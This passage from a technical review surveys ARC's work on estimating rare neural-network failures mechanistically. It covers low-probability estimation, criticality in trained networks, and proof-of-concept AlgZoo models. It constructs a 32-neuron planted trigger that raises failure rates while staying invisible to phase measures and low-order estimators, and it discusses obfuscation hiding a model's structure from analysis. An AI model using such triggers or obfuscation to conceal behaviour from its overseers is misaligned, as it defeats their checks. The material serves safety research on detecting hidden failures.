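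Importance sampling did better, probably because it runs the model on real inputs, whereas the recombination step is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton rescale the activations to make the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at extreme values. Importance sampling does have to find inputs that trigger the output, and Wu and Hilton describe a case where it can't. In that case, the output depends on a hash of the input, and hash functions are designed so that only trial and error can find an input with a given hash.

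Neither result comes from a fully mechanistic estimate, because the activation methods also start from samples. In the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a researcher working on ARC's agenda still called the study "a negative result about our agenda", though not a conclusive one.

The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. The importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They introduce a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

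Parulekar and Liu also apply multilevel splitting to the activations just before the model computes its logits. On the same models, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model under their own loss. When they penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but a method that scores well by overestimating does not necessarily distinguish likely failures from unlikely ones.

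Their sampler has to assume a distribution for the activations. During tuning, the median loss was about five times higher with a Gaussian than with a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability. Gaussian tails therefore fit poorly even in these small trained models. The sampler can also reach activations that no actual text produces. The reference data are weak for the rarest events, because 4.3 billion runs contain only about four hits at a probability of $10^{-9}$, giving a relative error of 48 percent.

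### Rare answers from larger models

Other recent work keeps the prompt fixed and studies the randomness in how a model chooses its words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests when 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each.

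To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, they create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method can estimate a probability of about $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers, where plain sampling would produce no harmful answer 95 percent of the time. But the reference estimates used 10,000 answers per request, which would include only about one harmful answer at that probability. The comparison therefore can't confirm the method's accuracy for much rarer harmful answers.

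*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also samples whole answers, moving from one to another with a Markov chain that favors the rare behavior. This requires generating text repeatedly, which the methods that work on activations avoid.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to predict a model's harmful behavior across billions of queries. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest such probability in a much larger set. The forecast assumes that the test queries represent the later ones and that the largest probabilities already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. If a failure has a separate cause that no test query activates, such as a planted trigger, the observed probabilities don't reflect it. A mechanistic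 estimate may not rely on such assumptions.

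## Where trained networks lie between order and chaos

A phase describes the average behavior of many networks whose weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. Training produces a single set of weights that no longer comes from that distribution. We can still measure how much a trained network stretches small differences between inputs, but the result depends on which inputs and directions we average over. Researchers have made many such measurements, and they often conclude that good networks are close to critical. Most of these studies don't use "critical" in the sense that applied to the networks in ARC's contest. The contest's first round suggested that criticality is bad for mechanistic estimation, but that may not apply to the trained networks in these studies.

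### Three meanings of criticality

Poole and colleagues' phases classify networks by how sensitive they are to their inputs. Many authors report this sensitivity as a Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average growth per layer in the logarithm of a small distance between two signals. For random networks, *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) gives the conversion $\lambda=\tfrac12\ln\chi_1$. The ordered, critical and chaotic erf networks therefore have exponents of $-0.19$, 0 and 0.065.

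Training can be chaotic too, though this is irrelevant to an estimator, which receives the finished weights. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, took a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, made copies with every weight changed by a tiny amount, and trained them all on handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 10, far above the usual values, the distance between the copies' weights roughly doubled with each pass through the data. Training was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point showed this divergence. *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (2024) computes similar exponents for the rate of divergence in 8,000 training runs.

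In neuroscience, a brain is critical if activity neither dies out nor spreads without limit. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) adapts this idea by dividing the average activity of a network's output layer by that of its input layer and counting a ratio of 1 as critical. But rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases changes this ratio, just as it changes gradient size, so the ratio does not indicate the phase. In the random networks of *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), the edge of chaos and a critical line for activity meet only where the weight variance is 1 and there are no biases.

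### Networks fed their own output

Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020) provided early evidence in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* that the best networks are near the boundary between order and chaos. They removed the final layer from image classifiers and repeatedly fed the output back in. They classed a network as ordered if two nearly identical images ended up in the same place, and as chaotic if they stayed apart. A network with two hidden layers, trained on pictures of clothing, had its lowest test loss after seven passes through the data, when it was close to the boundary. It then became chaotic as it began to overfit. Two larger architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, started out chaotic and moved towards the boundary as their accuracy improved. A very deep DenseNet stayed chaotic unless the researchers added regularization, such as weight decay, which keeps weights small.

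Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, studied a simpler case, a single hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons. They determined the phase from the mean and variance of the layer's weights. The weight variance started at 0.25, in the ordered phase, and rose steadily during training. Test loss was lowest when the variance reached about 1, the critical value. The right amount of weight decay held it there and gave the best test accuracy. With momentum, a common method of speeding up training by reusing earlier updates, the variance rose ten times as fast at the usual setting of 0.9, but the network drifted towards chaos even without momentum.

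In *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions* (2025), a recurrent network crossed between order and chaos several times during training. Its test loss was lowest at the first crossing into chaos, after 114 passes through the data.

Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly, but image classifiers aren't normally fed their own output. For the classifiers in these experiments, the phase is therefore that of a hypothetical network made of infinitely many copies of the real one, which in Zhang and colleagues' case has only one hidden layer. Calculating the phase from the mean and variance also treats trained weights as if they were still independent random numbers.

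### Eighty image classifiers

Vock and Meisel made the largest comparison, of 80 published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Besides the activity ratio, they measured sensitivity to inputs with an exponent, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a network stretches any small change to an image, divided by the number of modules in the network. The exponent has tended to fall over the past decade (its rank correlation with year is $-0.46$), while accuracy has risen. The exponent and the activity ratio explained 32 to 50 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7 to 20 percent for the numbers of parameters and modules. When they trained small networks with a penalty that pushed the exponent towards zero, the networks became more accurate at recognizing digits.

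This is reasonable evidence that sensitivity is related to accuracy, but it doesn't show which phase the networks are in. All 80 had positive exponents, which Vock and Meisel call supercritical. But their exponent depends on the most stretched direction, whereas $\chi_1$ averages over all directions, so the exponent can be positive even in a critical random network. In a wide linear layer with a weight variance of 1, the largest stretch factor is 2. Across 12 such layers it is about 5.8, an exponent of 0.15 per layer, although $\chi_1$ is exactly 1.

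Dividing by depth also makes deep networks look closer to critical than shallow ones. A classifier has to turn differences between images into differences of a certain size between its outputs, and a deeper classifier does not need more total stretching. If the total stretching factor is 1,000, the exponent is 0.69 with 10 layers and 0.07 with 100. Depth alone can't explain Vock and Meisel's result, because the total factor also predicted accuracy without being divided by depth. But that factor depends on the scale of the outputs, since halving all the logits halves it without changing any predicted class.

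### Stretching at the boundary, shrinking elsewhere

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) measured sensitivity separately for each input. They trained tanh networks to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. The largest Lyapunov exponent was high along the boundary between the classes and lower elsewhere. As depth increased, the total stretching at the boundary leveled off, while the second-largest stretching factor kept shrinking exponentially. The deeper networks therefore expanded differences in one direction and contracted them in every other.

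A 16-layer network trained on handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Its exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger for images it was more likely to misclassify. In the circle task, the pattern faded as the networks got wider.

After training, the distribution of exponents over inputs was centered near zero, even in networks that started in the ordered or chaotic phase. The distribution included both inputs where differences grew and inputs where they shrank, so a center near zero doesn't mean that most differences kept their size.

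A single $\chi_1$ hides variation between directions in the same way. Suppose one layer preserves differences in all 100 directions, while another stretches them tenfold in one direction and erases them in the other 99. The average squared stretching is 1 for both layers, so both would count as critical.

### Skip connections and normalization

Most modern networks have two components that the MLPs in ARC's work lack. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layers build up a running sum. Layer normalization rescales a signal to a standard size. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) showed that skip connections in random networks replace exponential growth or decay with slower growth or decay, often following a power of the depth. They write that these networks "hover over the boundary between stability and chaos."

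Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, analyzed the two components together. Let $\mu$ be the strength of the skip connection, which is 1 for plain addition. If we add both components to the erf examples, their formula replaces $\chi_1$ with

$$(1-\mu^2)\,\chi_1+\mu^2 .$$

In the ordered example, the depth scale over which small differences shrink rises from 2.6 layers without skip connections to 32 layers at $\mu=0.95$. At $\mu=1$ it is infinite, and the network counts as critical for any weight variance. Doshi and colleagues also trained image classifiers with 100 blocks. The classifiers trained well from a variety of starting weights at $\mu=1$, but at $\mu=0.5$ they did so only near the critical line.

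The correlation map shows what this kind of criticality involves. At $\mu=1$, each layer in the erf examples adds a contribution of size 1 to the running sum, which has size $\ell$ after $\ell$ layers. The correlation between two inputs then follows

$$c_{\ell+1}=c_\ell+\frac{C(c_\ell)-c_\ell}{\ell+1},$$

where $C$ is the map of the plain network. The correlation moves towards the same final value as before, but each layer takes only a fraction of the usual step. Over 100 layers, the fractions add up to about 4.2 full steps. Two unrelated inputs end up with $1-c$ at about 0.18 under the ordered settings and 0.78 under the chaotic ones, roughly what the plain networks reach after three or four layers.

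So the phases still exist, but a random network of this type would have to be extremely deep to get far into either phase. Even 10,000 layers amount to fewer than nine full steps. At ordinary depths, such a network shows little of the ordered phase's concentration or the chaotic phase's forgetting. For estimation it may resemble a shallow network, although it is unclear how an estimator's errors would add up over 100 separate nonlinear steps.

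Transformers also have attention, which mixes information between the tokens of a text. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated how similar the tokens' representations become in a transformer with random weights. If the weights that control attention are small, each token draws about equally on all the others, and the representations can become identical, a failure called rank collapse. If those weights are too large, each token draws on a few arbitrary others, and training becomes unstable. Small weights avoid both problems if the skip connections are strong enough for the network's depth. In tests, 60-layer transformers that started in either bad regime failed to train.

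In rank collapse, the token vectors within one text converge. This resembles the ordered phase, but it does not imply a small spread in outputs across texts, because two texts can each collapse to a single vector and still produce different outputs.

### Inside trained language models

These results are for random starting weights. There are only a few measurements of trained transformers, mostly on small models. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) followed two language models through training, using eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens. The single-layer exponent in the table is the logarithm of a layer's largest stretching factor, minus the growth in the signal's size. The whole-model exponent is the logarithm of the largest stretching factor for all the layers together, divided by the number of layers.

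| | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-160M (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average single-layer exponent before training | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Average single-layer exponent after training | 2.32 | 2.17 |
| Whole-model exponent before training | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Whole-model exponent after training | about 1.1 | 0.58 |

After training, a typical layer of the larger model stretches some direction almost ninefold relative to the signal. If every layer stretched the same direction, the total stretch would be about 200 billion-fold. The measured total is about 1,000-fold, so consecutive layers usually stretch different directions the most.

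We can't determine the phase from these numbers, because they all describe the most stretched direction and are positive even before training. The whole-model exponents also include any growth in the signal's overall size, which is irrelevant to the phase. Farid lists the full range of stretching factors in larger models as an open problem.

The result in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) is easier to interpret because its 96-million-parameter language model applies the same attention layer repeatedly. The trained model's largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.196, which indicates mild chaos and would correspond to a $\chi_1$ of about 1.5 in a wide random network. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also reports signs of chaos in the internal dynamics of language models, so "near critical" may be the wrong description of trained transformers.

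### From near critical to hard to estimate

Even if a trained network had a $\chi_1$ of 1 at every layer, its averages could still be easy to estimate. A linear network that only rotates its inputs meets this condition, and running it once on the mean input gives its exact average output.

High sensitivity doesn't make an average hard to estimate either. Take $\tanh(100(x-1))$, where $x$ is a standard Gaussian. Its mean squared slope is about 32, which suggests strong expansion, but its slope is below one millionth for 95 percent of inputs. The function is close to 1 when $x$ is above 1, which happens 16 percent of the time, and close to $-1$ otherwise. Its average is therefore about $-0.68$, and anyone who knows where the jump is can work this out without sampling.

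Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove a related result about classifiers for two overlapping Gaussian clusters. The output of the ideal classifier under squared error changes quickly at the boundary between the classes and is nearly flat far from it. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the ideal classifier's logit has the same slope everywhere. Where one class has a probability of 99.995 percent, the cross-entropy logit is about 11,000 times as sensitive as the squared-error output. But both classifiers have the same boundary, so they make the same mistakes and have the same error rate.

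Training can also undermine the argument that errors in the means cannot grow relative to the spread, because the weights may no longer be independent of those errors. In the earlier example, a layer stretches one direction tenfold and erases the other 99. If an estimator's error lies along the stretched direction, its square grows 100-fold. If the inputs also vary only along that direction, the spread grows 100-fold too, and the variance-normalized error stays the same. But if the inputs vary mostly in the erased directions, the spread may shrink while the error grows. If the error lies in the erased directions, it disappears, yet $\chi_1$ is the same in all three cases.

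ARC's theorems assume Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction, but photographs and text vary much more in some directions than in others. Doshi and colleagues have a test for the phase that takes little compute and uses derivatives between the last two layers. It works on random networks with repeated blocks because their later layers are statistically alike. In a trained network, the test would have to cover every layer, and the result would still average over directions in which real inputs hardly vary.

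A more direct test would measure the spread by running pairs of real inputs through a trained network and recording how similar their signals are at each layer. It would then add a small error to an estimator's means at one layer and compare the error's growth with the change in the spread. None of these studies of trained networks reports such a comparison.

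## Learned structure that the phase does not register

$\chi_1$ is an average over all the neurons in a layer, but a failure may depend on only a few of them. A small change to the weights can therefore greatly raise a network's failure rate without changing its phase. Training makes many such changes, based on how they affect the output.

### A trigger made of 32 neurons

Take the critical erf network with width 1,024 and 32 hidden layers, and alter one neuron in each layer:

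1. In the first layer, rescale the neuron's incoming weights to a vector $v$ of length 1, so that $v\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian. Then set its pre-activation to $4(v\cdot x-5)$.
2. In each later layer, let the altered neuron receive only the previous altered neuron's activation, multiplied by 4.
3. Cut the altered neurons' connections to all other hidden neurons. Add $2.5(t+1)$ to the output, where $t$ is the activation of the last altered neuron.

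The function erf preserves signs, and the repeated factor of 4 pushes the signal towards $-1$ or $1$. For almost every input, $t$ is therefore very close to $-1$ and adds nothing to the output. About 2.9 inputs in 10 million resemble the pattern $v$ closely enough that $v\cdot x$ exceeds 5. For those inputs, $t$ is close to 1 and the output rises by 5.

Suppose the network fails when its output exceeds its average by more than eight standard deviations, or about 2.3. If the original output were Gaussian, the failure probability would be $6\times10^{-16}$. The trigger raises it to $2.9\times10^{-7}$, about 460 million times as high. The original output may have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but even if its failure probability were $10^{-12}$, the trigger would raise it almost 300,000-fold.

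Meanwhile $\chi_1$ falls from 1 to about 0.998. The altered neurons are on the flat part of erf for nearly every input, so they transmit almost nothing of small differences, and each layer loses one ordinary neuron out of 1,024. The average squared weight in a layer of this size already varies by about 0.14 percent between random draws, so a drop of about 0.2 percent would be hard to notice.

The same 32 neurons also work as a trigger in the other two phases. In the ordered erf network, most differences between inputs fade, but near the threshold the altered neurons magnify a small difference about 4.5-fold per layer. In the chaotic network, an estimator could normally ignore everything except the last layers. With the trigger in place, an estimator that did so would miss the failure, because the information about $v\cdot x$ enters at the first layer and never mixes with the rest.

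### Why a low-order estimate misses it

Covariance propagation ($K=2$) handles the first altered neuron correctly because its pre-activation is Gaussian. The neuron's activation has a mean just above $-1$ and a standard deviation of about 0.001. The second altered neuron's pre-activation then has mean $-4$ and standard deviation 0.004. Its true distribution is a spike at $-4$ and a tiny spike near 4. The algorithm replaces this with a Gaussian whose mean is 1,000 standard deviations below zero, so the trigger disappears from the calculation after one layer.

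Mean propagation ($K=1$) errs in the opposite direction. It assigns the second altered neuron a variance of about 7.4, which is the layer's average variance times the neuron's squared weight, and so treats the neuron as positive on 7 percent of inputs.

Tracking a few more cumulants wouldn't help. For an event of small probability $p$, the third cumulant in standard units is about $1/\sqrt p$ and the fourth is about $1/p$. For the trigger, these are roughly 1,900 and 3.5 million, and the cumulants keep growing with order. Cumulant propagation relies on higher cumulants being smaller. ARC expects the same difficulty in trained networks, where particular higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important.

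An estimator that misses the trigger still meets the matching sampling principle at small budgets, because sampling misses it too. Sampling becomes more accurate only after about 3.5 million runs. But structure can also distort ordinary averages, and then sampling becomes more accurate after only a few runs. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that computes ($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$) from random bits. Mean propagation multiplies the probabilities of the two halves and gets 1/16, but the true answer is 1/8 because both halves use $x_2$. If a circuit used "and" to combine 20 copies of a single random bit, mean propagation would give about one in a million instead of one half, and ten runs would be enough to reveal the error.

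The hard part of analyzing the trigger network is finding the 32 neurons. Someone who knows about them can compute the network's failure probability, $1-\Phi(5)$, in one line.

### Networks that encode formulas

In the worst case, even full knowledge of the weights may not be enough, because a network can encode any Boolean formula. Take a formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", where each variable is 0 or 1. This clause fails only when $a=b=0$ and $c=1$, so a single neuron can detect the failure:

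$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b).$$

For each clause $i$, a neuron outputs $v_i=1$ when the clause fails and $v_i=0$ otherwise. One more neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-v_1-\dots-v_m)$, outputs 1 if none of the $m$ clauses fail and 0 otherwise. The network's average output over random bits is therefore the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, and multiplying it by the number of assignments gives the number of solutions. If the inputs are Gaussian, an extra layer can first convert each number to a bit according to its sign, and steep enough weights make the error as small as desired.

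Computing such averages exactly is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. That counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. Even telling an average of zero from a tiny positive one would determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

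This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, because sampling can't do these things either. With 10,000 runs, a sampler estimates the fraction of satisfying assignments to within about half a percentage point. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, the sampler's estimate will almost certainly be zero, and the principle allows a mechanistic estimator to give the same answer.

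Obfuscation is a more direct threat, because it hides a network's structure without affecting sampling. In an essay for the Alignment Research Center, Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites a program without changing its behavior, so that no efficient observer can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. An observer could no longer expect to find a recognizable chain of 32 neurons in a network obfuscated this way. Winer concludes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights like this, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case.

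These arguments rest on unproved but widely held assumptions. If they are true, no single efficient estimator can take an arbitrary network's weights alone and return its exact average or a rare-failure probability with small relative error. Obfuscation makes it doubtful that a mechanistic estimator given only the weights could even match sampling on every network. ARC agrees that a good estimate for a worst-case program without any advice is "too much to ask for."

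The hardness results don't rule out an estimator that works for typical weights from a known distribution, as Wu and colleagues' does for wide random networks, or one that receives help that depends on the particular weights. They also leave open whether trained networks are among the hard cases.

### Why ARC expects an explanation to exist

According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the estimator should assume by default that a system has no structure, then revise its estimate for any structure that someone points out. For the trigger network, this revision raises the estimate from the default of $6\times10^{-16}$ to $2.9\times10^{-7}$.

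This only works if there is always something to point out. ARC calls that assumption the no-coincidence principle, after an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If a system behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely for a random system of its kind, there should be a structural reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits that map each $3n$-bit input to a different $3n$-bit output. The unlikely behavior is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

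There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and each has about a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output, so a random circuit should have about $2^n$ of these cases. The chance that it has none is roughly $e^{-2^n}$, which for $n=10$ is about $10^{-445}$. This avoids the problem with Dunbar and Aaronson's version for neural networks, where the expected number of cases is only one. According to the conjecture, every circuit with none of these cases has a short explanation that a program can check.

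*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, bases the idea on the record of mathematics and physics. Christiano argues that when a simulation gives an unexpected result, such as billiard balls spending more time on one side of a table, people have in essentially every case eventually understood it well enough for their calculations to agree approximately with the experiment. That record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about a network with billions of weights, because it consists of phenomena that people found interesting and could study by hand.

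Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the principle also has bold consequences. It implies that we should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

### Advice gathered during training

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$. The seed determines the starting weights and the choice of training data. ARC conjectures that some explaining algorithm $E$ turns the same seed into advice $E(s)$ that lets a mechanistic estimator match sampling on average over seeds, and that $E$ takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining takes as long as training,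 the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small increase to accept for avoiding a catastrophe.

This is also ARC's answer to obfuscation. A model's structure may be hard to find in the finished weights, but it formed during training, so an observer who follows training can record each piece as it appears. Winer's essay describes the hope that whenever the model learns a fact, that fact is also added to the advice. If the model later used the fact in a harmful plan, the estimator would have it too.

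Some advice may be impossible to check. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. The explaining algorithm can detect this but can't give a short proof of it from the final weights. ARC accepts this and lets the estimator use the advice unchecked. Its alternative is to require checkable advice and allow the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, the estimate could then take up to a million times longer.

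ARC's leading idea is to give the advice as a structured distribution of weights. The estimator would use this distribution instead of treating every weight as an independent Gaussian, and the trained network would look like a typical draw from it. For the trigger network, the distribution could fix the weights of the 32 altered neurons and leave the rest random. The estimator would then compute the trigger exactly and use cumulants for everything else. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case problem, the kind ARC can already solve for wide random networks.

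Such a distribution amounts to a compressed description of the network. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so in principle a very short program describes it. But that program must repeat the whole training run. Winer suggests that useful advice might combine this short program with longer ones that rebuild the network faster.

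ARC says that compression doesn't quite work as stated, because a model might begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its own weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the function's output, which a compressed description of the weights would not provide.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can find the right explanations with a practical amount of compute. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory that connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering the theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle.

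Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer plans to decide which facts deserve an explanation. For a network with a trillion weights, it hopes to find one explanation of about the same size that would let an estimator answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might require extra advice roughly as long as the question. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, and the estimator would handle them by using more computing time. Facts about the outside world, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack", would still have to come from data.

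This is a clearer target than ARC had in 2025, but it's still a plan. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure must be found and used, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

### Training on a mechanistic estimate

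There have been a few small tests on trained weights. Wu and colleagues ran one, which they call mechanistic distillation. They trained a width-8 student to match a random width-16 teacher, using a mechanistic estimate of the student's error. Both were ReLU networks with four hidden layers.

For one output neuron, let $A$ be the teacher's output and $B$ the student's. The quantity to minimize is

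$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb{E}A-\mathbb{E}B)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,A+\mathrm{Var}\,B-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

Every term is a mean, a variance or a covariance, all of which covariance propagation can estimate. To get the covariance between the two networks, the team treated them as one network of width 24 whose two parts share an input but have no connections between them. The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so the team could use its gradient to train the student without running any inputs.

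For comparison, the team trained another student in the usual way, with 36 random inputs per step, which took about the same amount of computation. Each student trained for 256 steps, and both learned to match the teacher to some extent.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the usual method was slightly more efficient. First, their estimator has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Second, the usual method's errors come from random inputs, so they change at every step and tend to average out, whereas the estimator's bias can repeatedly push the student in the same wrong direction. The experiment shows that training on an estimate is possible, but its tiny student and random teacher make it a weak test of learned structure.

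### A trained second layer

ARC has partly solved a case in which training can produce arbitrary weights. The network has one very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights, and gradient descent trains only the weights from that layer to the output. A final activation function then acts on the weighted sum. Cumulant propagation can fail here because the trained weights may make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones.

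ARC instead approximates the weighted sum as a polynomial in the inputs, written in terms of Hermite polynomials, whose cumulants follow from its coefficients. With a single Gaussian input $x$ and the polynomial $ax+b(x^2-1)$, the mean is 0, the variance is $a^2+2b^2$ and the third cumulant is $6a^2b+8b^3$. With many inputs, the coefficients form large tables, and each cumulant is a sum over ways of multiplying these tables.

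The tables are the advice. ARC found that they are short enough if the equivalent number of samples, $1/\varepsilon^2$, is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. It also believes that an explaining algorithm can learn them alongside gradient descent. The remaining problem is to add up the products quickly enough. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but when ARC described this work in November 2025, it was still looking for a faster method for less extreme widths. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as a key challenge.

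### Tiny trained models

The most thorough attempts to explain trained networks are in ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. ARC judges an explanation by whether it leads to a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy.

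| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest model compares two scores whose difference is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs. The positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six sectors of the plane. In four sectors, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the model always answers correctly. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so the model is wrong only in a thin wedge. The width of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

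ARC also tests whether such an explanation is complete by counting its surprises in bits. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way counts as one bit. The explanation of the smallest model has about 40 bits of surprise, 22 of them from the close agreement between coefficients. An explanation is complete if training applied at least as many bits of selection to the weights, and ARC considers this plausible here.

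Checking every sector becomes impractical as models get deeper, because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter model, it found several meaningful neurons. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and another tracks how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Others compute the maximum with a different number left out.

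These findings were enough for ARC to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but they didn't lead to a good estimate for the trained model. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections that don't fit the same pattern, and small approximation errors become significant in the more complex neurons. ARC has published the trained model as an open challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate matched sampling. To rule out lucky guesses, it proposes adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the model.

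Nobody is close to estimating a large language model's behavior faster than by sampling. Christiano notes that the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves random math problems from a simple distribution is to run it. He thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
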